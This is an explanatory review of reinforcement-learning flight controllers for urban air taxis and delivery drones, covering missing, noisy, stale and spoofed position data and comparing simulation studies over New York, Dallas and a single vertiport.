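# Safety and reliability of learned flight control for urban air mobility under limited sensing

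## Urban air mobility, learned controllers and limited sensing

Urban air mobility (UAM) is the transport of passengers and cargo over cities, mostly by electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). Advanced air mobility is a wider term that also covers regional flights. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) treats UAM as the dense, short-range part of advanced air mobility, with flights between dedicated landing sites, or vertiports, in and around large cities. Delivery drones use much of the same low airspace.

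One proposal is to steer this traffic by giving each aircraft a learned controller, or policy. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the aircraft observes into commands. A computer tunes it by trial and error in simulation. A policy can do well when it receives accurate positions for everything nearby, but over a city it often won't receive them. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, radio messages arrive late or not at all, and some aircraft broadcast nothing. So far, researchers have relied mostly on simulation to study how much safety a learned controller loses under these conditions and what can limit the loss.

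### Air taxis and delivery drones in late 2026

No American eVTOL carried a paying passenger in 2026. *The year in eVTOLs* (Aviation International News, 2026) reports that no eVTOL has yet earned a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the design approval required for routine commercial service. Electric and hybrid aircraft did fly real routes in about a dozen states under an FAA pilot programme. Their cargo included pharmaceuticals and a genetically modified pig heart, though the aeroplane that carried the heart uses a runway. The American developers Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation now aim to begin passenger operations in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Joby still has to make test flights with FAA pilots. In November, Archer's aircraft had permission only for demonstration flights from a runway, because it had not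 yet completed a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight.

China is further along with certification. EHang holds type, production and airworthiness certificates for the EH216-S, a pilotless passenger eVTOL, and its joint venture in Hefei holds an operating certificate, but public ticket sales still await a final approval. 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reported that the approval was delayed after a serious accident in June to a piloted light sport aircraft, which had no direct connection with EHang. The Hefei trial flights carry invited customers and journalists around a fixed sightseeing loop, according to 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026). The reported flight counts are hard to reconcile. In August, 大皖新闻 gave just over 3,000 flights for Hefei and Guangzhou combined, while a month later 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, reported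 a company figure of over 5,000 for Hefei alone.

Delivery drones are an ordinary commercial service by comparison. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, said it had made well over one million commercial deliveries by June (sUAS News, 2026, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*). By October, its service with the retailer Walmart could reach more than 3 million customers (Compton, 2026, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*). In November, Walmart announced 300 more sites with a second operator, Zipline (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Walmart Expands Nation’s Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*).

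The American rules on sensing for these drones are still unsettled. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, explains that an operator who wants to fly beyond visual line of sight must get a waiver or exemption and show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. A general rule, Part 108, is due by 7 December 2026 but was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposed text would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include flights to and from airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas, so drones could not rely on these aircraft to give way in the places that matter most for UAM. GAO also found that the FAA has not set out specific steps towards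 two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

No certified aircraft is publicly known to fly on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Pilotless aircraft can use conventionally programmed autopilots, for example to fly a fixed loop over a park, so the safety record of today's drones and air taxis provides little evidence about the safety of learned control. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian et al., 2022) lists the certification of neural networks in safety-critical roles among the field's open gaps. Regulators are still working out what evidence they would accept.

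### Layers of control

Flying the aircraft involves several jobs with very different deadlines. Stabilisation, the fastest, adjusts motors or control surfaces many times a second to hold the aircraft steady against gusts. Guidance turns a route into headings, speeds and climb rates. Separation assurance works further ahead, often tens of seconds or more, changing speed, height or heading to keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. If it fails, last-second collision avoidance commands a sharp manoeuvre regardless of the route. Contingency decisions determine whether to continue, hold, turn back or divert when the battery runs low or navigation fails.

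Razzaghi and colleagues show that researchers have applied reinforcement learning to most of these tasks, including low-level flight control. For dense traffic over cities, most of the work has been on separation assurance, along with guidance around obstacles and collision avoidance. One plausible reason is that engineers already have good classical methods for stabilisation, with well-understood mathematical guarantees, while separation in heavy traffic is harder to capture in hand-written rules. The number of possible conflicts grows with the number of pairs of aircraft (50 aircraft make 1,225 pairs), and a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another. A trained network's heavy computation happens before the flight, so each command needs only a quick calculation. Reinforcement learning suits contingency decisions less well, because the events that trigger them are rare and varied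 and a simulator has to generate them.

The layer also affects how a controller can fail. A separation policy normally sends a speed or heading to a conventional autopilot, which keeps the aircraft upright whatever the command. When the policy fails, the aircraft remain stable but come too close together. Most studies count these events as near mid-air collisions, but their distance thresholds differ.

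### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of all aircraft plus the wind. The learner, or agent, chooses an *action*, for example to slow by 5 m/s. The state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

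r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In flight this is more than a technicality. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty for a collision one minute ahead keeps 55% of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it keeps 0.2%, and the policy has almost no reason to act early.

The designer chooses the rewards, which might be +1 for arriving, −1 for each second an aircraft spends too close to another, and −0.01 for each change of speed. Because the policy is trained to maximize the expected total, it does better to keep its speed when a change would reduce the probability of a one-second violation by less than one percentage point. A larger penalty for violations lowers that threshold but does not eliminate it. This is one reason to use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor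 can correct or override the policy in flight.

An *episode* is one complete run, from departure to arrival, collision or a time limit. Training takes many episodes, and the early ones go badly because the policy starts out nearly random, so researchers train in simulation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one because large changes can ruin performance. A policy trained only on accurate observations is called a *nominal policy*, and its training has not prepared it for wrong or missing position data.

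City traffic complicates learning because every aircraft is an agent whose surroundings change as the others learn. A common approach is to train one network on the pooled experience of all the aircraft and give each aircraft a copy. In flight, each copy acts on its own local observations, so no central computer has to direct the aircraft. Razzaghi and colleagues note that training remains centralised because the traffic depends on the combined actions of all the aircraft.

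*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Transportation Services* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses an example based on Dallas, with five planned vertiports and aircraft modelled on Joby's four-passenger S4. Its policies direct aircraft carrying passengers between vertiports, a higher-level task than separation assurance, which it covers only in part. During training, a "critic" network with a central view of the traffic scores the aircraft's choices. The aircraft also exchange information, so each one decides using its own observation and an average of the others' observations. This helps them cooperate, but it also makes their decisions depend on a radio link that can fail.

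Two aircraft that use the same network also share its weaknesses. If one makes an error during a head-on approach in haze, the other may well make the same error, so a safety analyst cannot count the second aircraft as independent protection.

### What the controller cannot see

So far the agent has seen the state. Real aircraft rarely do. Researchers use the term *partial observability* for the condition in which the controller's observations do not determine the true state of the aircraft and the traffic. The standard mathematical model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has seven components:

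- S, the set of true states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when the new state is s′
- γ, the discount factor

The POMDP adds Ω and O to the ordinary model. Sensor faults change O. Jamming raises the probability of the observation "nothing received", and noise spreads the probability over many wrong positions. Park and colleagues use a multi-agent version, the decentralised POMDP, in which each aircraft observes only the vertiports and other aircraft within its own coverage.

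An agent in a POMDP cannot know the state, but it can keep a probability for every state given everything it has observed and done. This is the *belief state*, b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates it:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the traffic will be. The factor O then raises the weight of states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the decision, so the best policy needs only the belief.

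Suppose a drone approaching a crossing listens for broadcasts from other drones. Its receiver has a 70% chance of picking up a nearby drone's broadcast in any given second, and it never reports a drone that is absent. The drone now hears nothing. If it had also heard nothing before and started from a 10% chance that another drone was there, its estimate of that chance falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. If it heard another drone one second ago, and that drone cannot have left since, the estimate stays at 100%. A policy with memory can distinguish these cases, but a policy that sees only the present observation has to treat them alike because both are silent. The memoryless policy will therefore either brake at every empty crossing or fly on towards a drone that it detected a second earlier.

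Even when no messages are lost, memory lets a controller estimate quantities that are missing from a single observation. For example, it can estimate velocity, which a single position report does not contain, from two reports a second apart.

Nobody can compute the exact belief for dozens of aircraft with continuous positions and speeds, so designers approximate it. They may feed the policy a short stack of recent observations, place a conventional tracking filter in front of it, or use a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them. A pattern of lost messages that was absent from its training can leave a recurrent network with numbers that correspond to no sensible belief, and the error then persists after the messages return.

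### Five kinds of information loss

An aircraft determines its position mainly from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. Most designs combine GNSS with inertial sensors, which track movement over short periods without external signals. An aircraft locates others partly from the positions they broadcast. Aircraft use ADS-B, and drones use Remote ID, a short-range signal that authorities introduced chiefly so that people on the ground could identify a drone. Both normally carry positions from GNSS, so one GNSS fault can disrupt both an aircraft's own navigation and its neighbours' information about where it is. Radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and microphones do not depend on the other aircraft's cooperation. GAO gives examples of acoustic sensors, drones that combine received ADS-B with a camera, and operators who monitor the sky with ground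 radar.

Information is *missing* when an expected report does not arrive. Jamming or tall buildings can block GNSS signals entirely. ADS-B and Remote ID messages get lost on crowded channels, and Ghazanfari and colleagues describe attackers who flood the ADS-B channel. An aircraft without a transmitter broadcasts no reports for the whole flight.

*Noisy* information contains errors. Over cities, the typical cause is multipath, in which a satellite signal bounces off a building and the receiver computes a position from the longer path. Blur and glare cause similar problems for cameras. In textbook models, noise is independent from one moment to the next, so averaging reduces it. Multipath error can last as long as the aircraft stays in the same position relative to the satellites and buildings, so a policy trained on independent noise has trained on an easier problem than flying over a real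 street.

*Stale* information was correct when it was measured but is now out of date. Network delays affect the links between aircraft and the ground, and any traffic data that passes through a ground service. ADS-B and Remote ID positions also age between messages. With a reliable timestamp, the receiver can estimate where the other aircraft is now by projecting it along its last known course, but the estimate will be wrong if that aircraft has turned.

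An attacker can deliberately feed an aircraft false information. ADS-B messages are unencrypted and unauthenticated, so a transmitter on the ground can create ghost aircraft or alter identities. Remote ID has much the same weakness. Counterfeit satellite signals shift an aircraft's estimate of its own position. Ghazanfari and colleagues also list printed patterns that hide an aircraft from a camera's recognition software, and fake radar and lidar echoes. Filters that assume random error handle these attacks poorly because the attacker can make a false track smooth and plausible. The usual defence is to compare sources that one attacker is unlikely to control at the same time, such as a broadcast position and a radar return.

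Even a working sensor misses traffic that is *out of range or view*. A building hides an aircraft from cameras, lidar and radar, and can weaken its broadcasts too. Unlike a lost message, this gap is largely predictable, because a controller with a map and its own position can calculate which airspace its sensors cannot cover and slow the aircraft before it enters.

### A head-on meeting

A simple calculation shows how much these losses matter. Two drones fly straight at each other at 20 m/s each, must stay 100 m apart, and detect each other at 500 m. They close the 400 m before reaching the 100 m limit at 40 m/s, so they have 10 seconds to act.

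If the other drone's reported position makes it seem 60 m farther away along the line of flight than it is, the true gap is 40 m when the computed gap is 100 m. To be safe, the controller has to treat a computed gap of 160 m as its limit, which leaves 340 m, or 8.5 seconds.

A 3-second delay has a larger effect. If the other drone sends its position at a distance of 500 m, the true gap is 380 m when the message arrives, and 7 seconds remain. The delay can also cause a less obvious error. If the controller compares its own current position with the old position in the message, it computes a gap of 440 m and a remaining time of 8.5 seconds. A timestamp can correct this error but does not recover the 3 seconds.

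If only one drone reacts and it must move 100 m sideways in the time left, t, it needs a constant acceleration of 2 × 100 ÷ t². Halving the time therefore quadruples the acceleration it needs.

| Information about the other drone | Time left | Sideways acceleration | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and immediate | 10 s | 2.0 m/s² | 12° |
| 60 m position error | 8.5 s | 2.8 m/s² | 16° |
| 3-second delay | 7 s | 4.1 m/s² | 23° |
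| Both | 5.5 s | 6.6 m/s² | 34° |

A small drone can bank at 34°, but this would be a violent manoeuvre for an air taxi carrying passengers. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to decide to turn and to roll into the bank.

A position error across the line of flight does not shorten the time to react, but it can do more harm. Suppose the other drone is 30 m to the right of the controlled drone's track but is reported 30 m to the left, again an error of 60 m. The controller steers its drone 70 m to the right and computes a separation of 100 m. The true separation is 40 m, and the drone has crossed the other's path to get there.

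## Missing traffic data in simulated air-taxi corridors over New York

In the head-on example, the other drone's position always arrived, even if late or wrong. An aircraft with a failed receiver gets no positions. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) measured how much less safe learned controllers become when some aircraft in a simulated New York can't receive positions. Newer methods have overtaken their algorithms, but the researchers tested position error, heavier traffic, lost reception and missing equipment in the same simulated city, which makes the effects easier to compare.

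### The corridors and the commands

The simulated air taxis fly between 29 vertiports along existing helicopter routes over the city. The corridors have five lanes, stacked at 400, 700, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600 feet. Brittain and colleagues generated 20 days of traffic by assuming that air taxis would take 5% of the New York taxi market. Each vertiport has four parking spots, which limits the traffic to about 200 simultaneous flights. The simulation uses two aircraft models, an EC-135 helicopter and a generic air taxi.

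Every 4 seconds, each aircraft's policy chooses one of six commands: slow down, hold speed, speed up, descend, hold altitude or climb. Speeds range from 5 to 65 knots. The aircraft have to follow their routes, so they cannot turn away from each other. Brittain and colleagues count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft flying at each other at 65 knots close about 270 m between decisions, so a policy has to act several decisions ahead.

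The policy receives each neighbour's position, heading, speed, acceleration, last command and next five waypoints. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, notes that the real broadcast systems ADS-B and Remote ID were not designed to express an aircraft's short-term intentions. An aircraft with working reception in the New York simulation therefore receives much more information than either system would provide.

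### Attention over neighbouring aircraft

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of nearby aircraft keeps changing. One early solution was to give the network only the N closest aircraft, with N chosen in advance. Another was to feed the aircraft into a recurrent network one by one, from farthest to nearest, so that it would retain the most information about the nearest. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, argued that the nearest aircraft is not always the most important, because speed and direction matter too. They used an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their method, D2MAV-A, trains one shared network with PPO.

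The 2023 study uses the same idea. Let s be the list of numbers that describes the aircraft itself, and hᵢ the list that describes neighbour i. The network then makes four calculations:

1. It gives each neighbour a score, sᵀW₁hᵢ, where W₁ is a grid of numbers set during training.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one: ηᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).
3. It takes the weighted average of the neighbours' descriptions, c = Σᵢ ηᵢhᵢ.
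4. It computes tanh(W₂c), where W₂ is a second trained grid, and passes the result to the rest of the network together with s.

The average c has the same length for two neighbours as for forty, so one policy can handle any amount of traffic.

The averaging hides missing data. Suppose three neighbours have scores of 2, 0 and 0, which give them weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. If the first neighbour's report fails to arrive, the other two get 50% each. The weights still add up to one, and the network receives the same input as if the most important aircraft did not exist.

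The 2023 policy has no input that signals a failed receiver, though a designer could add one. Its only record of the past is its own last command, so it cannot tell whether there is no traffic nearby or its receiver has failed.

### What the reward trades off

In each 4-second step, an aircraft's reward is the sum of the terms that apply:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nearest aircraft inside the NMAC limit | −1 |
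| Nearest aircraft outside that limit but within 1 km, at a distance of d metres | −0.1 + 0.0001d |
| Climb or descend | −0.01 |
| Change speed | −0.001 |
| Every step, whatever happens | −0.001 |

The penalty for a climb command is ten times the penalty for a speed change, which favors trying speed changes first. If only the speed-change and near mid-air collision (NMAC) penalties are counted, a speed change raises the expected reward when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.1 percentage points.

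The distance penalty usually gives aircraft a reason to spread out long before they approach the 500-foot limit. An aircraft 500 m from its nearest neighbour loses 0.05 per step, five times the penalty for a climb command. The distance penalty depends only on the nearest aircraft, however, so a second one almost as close adds nothing to it.

The penalty for every step discourages aircraft from slowing down or waiting. However, one step inside the NMAC limit carries the same penalty as 1,000 steps of extra flight, or about 67 minutes. In the tests, the trained policy mostly held speed and altitude, as the designers intended.

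### Fleet size and position noise

Brittain and colleagues compared two learned methods, D2MAV-A and SACD-A. D2MAV-A originally controlled only speed, and they extended it with altitude commands. SACD-A, their new method, combines attention with the soft actor-critic algorithm, which adds a bonus for varied actions during training and can learn from old experience that PPO would have to discard. In the same 10,000 rounds of training, SACD-A processed 2.36 billion steps of experience and D2MAV-A processed 256 million. SACD-A's better results may therefore come partly from training on about nine times as much experience, and the study does not separate this effect from that of the method itself.

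The safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the separation logic divided by the probability without it. The unequipped baseline, in which every aircraft follows its flight plan, has a risk ratio of 1 by definition. A value of 0.05 means the logic prevents 19 out of 20 NMACs. Beating this baseline is a weak test, because it compares the policies with no separation at all rather than with human controllers or existing collision-avoidance systems.

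Each evaluation covered 100 randomly chosen three-hour periods. Brittain and colleagues plotted the results as curves and stated only one risk ratio as a number, 0.05.

| Test | Unequipped baseline | D2MAV-A | SACD-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fleets, accurate positions | 1 | Below 1 | Lower than D2MAV-A at every fleet size |
| Larger fleets, noisy positions | 1 | Below 1 | Lower than D2MAV-A with accurate positions |
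| Fewer aircraft receive traffic data | 1 | Rises | Rises, but stays well below D2MAV-A |
| Up to 75% of aircraft carry the logic | 1 | Lower than SACD-A | Higher than D2MAV-A |
| More than 75% carry the logic | 1 | Higher than SACD-A | Much lower, reaching 0.05 at 95% or more |

SACD-A's risk ratio levelled off at a fleet of 250 aircraft. The parking limit may explain some of this, since it stops the number of simultaneous flights from growing much beyond 200. Even at a constant risk ratio, if heavier traffic doubles the number of NMACs in the baseline, it doubles the number with the policy too.

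The horizontal position error had a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 10 m over New York, which is small next to the 152 m limit. The altitude error had a standard deviation of 100 feet, equal to the vertical limit. If only the neighbour's altitude carries this error, two aircraft at the same height will appear to be more than 100 feet apart in about a third of reports. SACD-A still did better under these conditions than D2MAV-A with perfect data. This is good evidence for the newer method, but the comparison does not show how much the noise reduced SACD-A's safety.

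### Aircraft that receive no traffic data

For the communication test, Brittain and colleagues fixed the fleet at 100 aircraft and varied the probability that an aircraft could receive data about the others. At the start, the simulator randomly set, once for each aircraft, whether it could receive this data. An aircraft that could not had no information about other traffic for its whole flight, but aircraft with working receivers still received data about it.

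If a share p of aircraft receive traffic data and aircraft meet at random, both aircraft in an encounter have the data with probability p², and neither has it with probability (1 − p)².

| Share of aircraft receiving data | Both informed | One informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 75% | 56% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose two blind aircraft are as likely to have a near mid-air collision as two unequipped ones. If a single informed aircraft could always resolve the conflict, the risk ratio at 75% reception would be about 0.06. If both aircraft had to be informed, it would be 0.44. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether one aircraft can avoid the other without its help. SACD-A's advantage over D2MAV-A grew as reception fell, which suggests that its informed aircraft were better at avoiding blind ones.

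The test is a reasonable model of a receiver that fails before take-off, or of an aircraft that never had one, but a poor model of most radio trouble in a city, where messages come and go. Suppose each neighbour sends an aircraft one report per second, and half of the reports are lost at random. The chance that the aircraft receives nothing from a given neighbour during a 4-second step is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and it will probably hear from that neighbour in the next step. In the New York test, 50% reception can be far more serious, because half of the aircraft receive nothing from anyone until they land.

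The test also leaves out delayed reports, buildings that hide only some neighbours, and aircraft that receive data but broadcast none, which makes them invisible to everyone else. Memory could not have helped the blind aircraft, because they had never received any traffic data to remember.

### Aircraft without the separation logic

In the equipage test, every aircraft remained visible, but some did not carry the separation logic and kept to their planned speeds and altitudes. This was the only test in which the older method, D2MAV-A, did better, with a lower risk ratio when 75% or fewer of the aircraft carried the logic.

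The reversal matters because air taxis will probably at first share the sky with many aircraft that do not run the same software. Brittain and colleagues suggest that D2MAV-A may adapt better to unequipped aircraft. SACD-A may have learned to depend more on the cooperation of other copies of itself. This would also fit the communication test, in which blind aircraft still ran the same network and so may have behaved in ways familiar to the other copies from training. The study did not test this explanation or make clear whether the policies had trained with blind or unequipped aircraft, so the results could describe policies prepared for these conditions or policies trained only for nominal ones.

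In the best result, 95% of aircraft carried the logic and the measured risk ratio was 0.05. At that level, only 0.25% of encounters involve two unequipped aircraft, and these would contribute 0.0025 to the risk ratio. About 95% of the remaining NMACs therefore occurred even though at least one of the aircraft had the logic.

### Noisy positions around a vertiport

In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024) studied a smaller and more crowded space, the circular airspace around a single vertiport. Aircraft enter through four gates 800 m from the centre and stay at one altitude. They cannot hover, and they steer only by changing heading, by up to 5° per second. Only one aircraft may land at a time, and each landing takes 60 seconds, so the others have to circle without colliding.

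The policy uses a recurrent network that reads the current observation and the previous two. Waltz and colleagues had to increase the traffic gradually during training, because a policy that started with 25 aircraft learned nothing useful. The successful policy sent all the aircraft around the vertiport in the same direction without being programmed to. The direction depended on the random numbers used in training, so two operators who trained their policies separately could have aircraft circling in opposite directions.

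Of 180 simulated runs with 5 to 30 aircraft, 8 had an accident, defined as two aircraft coming within 10 m of each other. All 8 had at least 20 aircraft. Most of the close approaches happened when an aircraft entered while another was near the gate. The accidents disappeared when Waltz and colleagues added a conventional rule that closes a gate when any aircraft is within 300 m of it, which suggests that much of the final safety comes from this hand-written rule.

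They kept this rule when they added random errors to the positions, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 100 m. Safety remained high at 10 and 20 m, but at 100 m accidents occurred again and aircraft came within 100 m of each other more often. Waltz and colleagues credit the network's memory for the good results at 10 and 20 m, but they did not test a version without memory. The errors were also independent from one second to the next, unlike multipath errors, which can last longer than the three observations the network uses. Although each aircraft acts on "local" information, it receives data on every other aircraft in the circle, so the study did not test missing traffic.

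Waltz and colleagues then flew the policy, without retraining, on five Crazyflies, drones that weigh about 27 grams. The drones circled at 0.15 m/s in a space 1.2 m in radius and landed one after another. A camera system in the room tracked them, and a laptop computed their headings. The flights show that the policy can steer real aircraft when an external system tracks their positions. They provide almost no evidence about how it would perform with an air taxi's sensors.

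### What shared observations are worth

Aircraft can fill some gaps by sharing their observations. In the Dallas simulation by Park and colleagues, a fleet in which all ten aircraft exchanged information served an average of 12.51 passengers. The average fell to 7.97 when only half did and 0.34 when none did. Aircraft that chose their actions at random served 2.48.

These numbers exaggerate the value of sharing. A policy that does worse than chance has failed to learn, so the result of 0.34 is weak evidence of how well competent aircraft could manage alone. Park and colleagues also counted passengers rather than collisions, and they trained each fleet for its own level of communication. They therefore did not test a radio failure, which would cut the link of a fleet that had learned to rely on it.

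Sabet offers more direct evidence on safety, although the controller in that study is conventional rather than learned. In simulations with unreliable onboard sensors and 150 aircraft per square kilometre, one version of the controller used only its own aircraft's sensors, and another also exchanged messages with neighbouring aircraft. With messages, aircraft lost track of a neighbour 201 times instead of 14,636, and conflicts fell from about 21 to 1. The version with messages also flew more cautiously and completed fewer flights, so sharing does not explain all of the improvement.

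### Delay, packet loss and mixed fleets since 2023

Recent work on attention has done more to improve the policies than to test the information they rely on. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) replaces the single attention step with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which compares all the neighbours with one another as well as with the aircraft itself. Aziz and Wei set the distance for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 500 feet. A one-layer transformer averaged 0.002 NMACs per simulated episode, compared with 0.027 for an attention-only policy and 0.037 for a three-layer transformer. They also tested route layouts that were absent from training, which is an advance, but they assumed accurate ADS-B and error-free communications.

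Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, let two delivery companies train separate policies for drones that share routes near Dallas. One company's drones detect others at 1,000 m and the other's at 750 m. NMACs, defined here as approaches within 100 m, averaged 0.22 per episode when both fleets used learned policies and 0.77 when both followed hand-written rules. The rate was lowest, at 0.006, when the better-equipped fleet used a learned policy and the other followed rules. A plausible reason is that a policy can learn to anticipate fixed rules more easily than a partner that is still learning. Mixed traffic looks much less dangerous here than it did over New York, but the rule-based drones near Dallas also tried to avoid conflicts, while the unequipped air taxis over New York did not. Sharifi and colleagues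 cannot isolate the effect of sensing range, because the fleet with the shorter range was also slower.

Sabet's study examines delay and packet loss more closely. Six drones in flight exchanged their positions and short-term plans directly by radio ten times a second, and simulations extended the test to up to 250 aircraft per square kilometre. The share of messages that got through fell from 82–85% at 50 aircraft per square kilometre to 31% at 250. Heavy traffic can therefore cause the loss of information that makes it dangerous. Brittain and colleagues could not observe this effect because they varied reception while keeping the fleet at 100 aircraft.

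Delay made many of the messages useless even when they arrived. In Sabet's worst setting, with a typical delay of 250 milliseconds and 6% of packets lost, 76% of messages missed their deadline at the lowest density and 91% at 150 aircraft per square kilometre. At the higher density, moving from the best to the worst radio conditions reduced completed flights from 853 to 507 an hour, while activations of the last-resort collision-avoidance system rose only from 682 to 717. The controller reduced traffic flow to limit the loss of safety, which a policy can do only if its inputs indicate that the information is poor.

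The tolerable delay depends on speed and spacing. In *RVC-NMPC* (2025), a conventional controller for agile drones tolerated delays of up to 50 milliseconds, but collisions rose significantly when delays exceeded 100 milliseconds. Air taxis that make decisions every 4 seconds and stay hundreds of metres apart have more time to react, but they also take longer to change course.

Researchers have begun to train policies for such conditions too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) includes traffic tracks that vanish at random during flight, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) deals with positions that arrive on time but are false.

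## Training drones to keep apart when GPS positions are false

A drone with a false GPS position has a complete but wrong picture of the traffic, whereas an aircraft with a failed receiver in the New York simulation saw no traffic. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, trained a policy for false GPS positions by giving it such positions in simulation. They compared it with a nominal policy at rising levels of corruption. The result is a *degradation curve*, a plot of safety against the amount of information lost or corrupted.

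### How one false position reaches every drone nearby

A drone's receiver measures its distance to several satellites by timing their signals, then computes its position from those distances. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways buildings can distort the timing. In multipath, the receiver picks up the direct signal and its reflections together, which can make the measured distance too long or too short. If a building blocks the direct signal, the receiver may track only a reflection, whose longer path makes the measured distance too long. Standard models can correct errors from satellite clocks and the atmosphere, but there is no general correction for reflections because they depend on the buildings near the receiver.

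A drone navigates by its GPS position and broadcasts that position through Remote ID, so one GPS error gives both the drone and its neighbours a false picture of the traffic. If several drones have bad reception, each one combines its own error with the errors in the broadcasts it receives. Ground radar can check the positions of airliners, but the drones in this study rely on broadcasts alone.

GPS errors do the most harm when they differ between drones. Suppose two drones are 150 m apart on an east–west line. If both GPS positions are 60 m too far east, the calculated gap is still 150 m. If the 60 m errors instead point away from each other, the calculated gap is 270 m, and if they point towards each other, it is 30 m.

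Remote ID does little to limit these errors. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires a reported position to be within 100 feet (30 m) of the true position with 95% probability. Manufacturers have to meet this requirement only under test conditions, and operators don't have to monitor accuracy in flight. A position can be up to one second old when the drone transmits it. One company asked for 30-foot accuracy, a delay of 0.1 seconds and four messages a second to support collision avoidance. The FAA kept the looser requirements for Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate".

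### Position errors in real streets

Zongo and colleagues let false positions differ from the true ones by up to 60 m east or west and up to 60 m north or south. They cite *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons* (2025), for which Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues drove a car with a commercial receiver around the centre of Columbus, Ohio, and collected 21,205 distance measurements. When buildings blocked the satellite, most distance errors lay between −25 and 100 m. Errors of 20 to 60 m were notably more common in the deeper street canyons.

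However, these are errors in the distance to a single satellite, and the resulting position error can be larger or smaller. In a field test described in *Geometrical portrait of Multipath error propagation in GNSS Direct Position Estimation* (2025), a distance error of 39.7 m produced a position error of 46.1 m.

In *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured position errors directly at three sites in Hong Kong. They compared the standard calculation with one that gives less weight to outlying measurements. The averages below are three-dimensional root mean square errors.

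| Site | Average error, standard method | Average error, outlier-resistant method | Spikes, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfront with buildings on one side | 35 m | 31 m | 60–120 m |
| Beside a high-rise | 75 m | 52 m | Up to about 280 m |
| Surrounded by high-rises | 132 m | 113 m | Sometimes over 400 m |

The receiver was at street level and worked without inertial sensors. A drone above the street has a clearer view of the sky and usually carries such sensors, so its errors should normally be smaller. Still, 60 m looks like a plausible large error rather than the largest possible in a city.

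### The corruption model

The simulated airspace has two delivery routes, each about 10 km long, that cross and later merge. Zongo and Wei (2026) report about 65 drones per episode in a follow-up study of the same airspace, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. The drones cruise at 20 m/s and can fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. Once a second, each drone's policy lowers its speed by 2.57 m/s, holds it or raises it by the same amount. The drones cannot turn, climb or descend to avoid traffic. Two drones less than 100 m apart count as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

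The policy receives six numbers each for its own drone and up to five neighbours within 500 m: two coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and last command. Remote ID messages need not include the distance to the destination or the last command, so a real system would need another channel for them.

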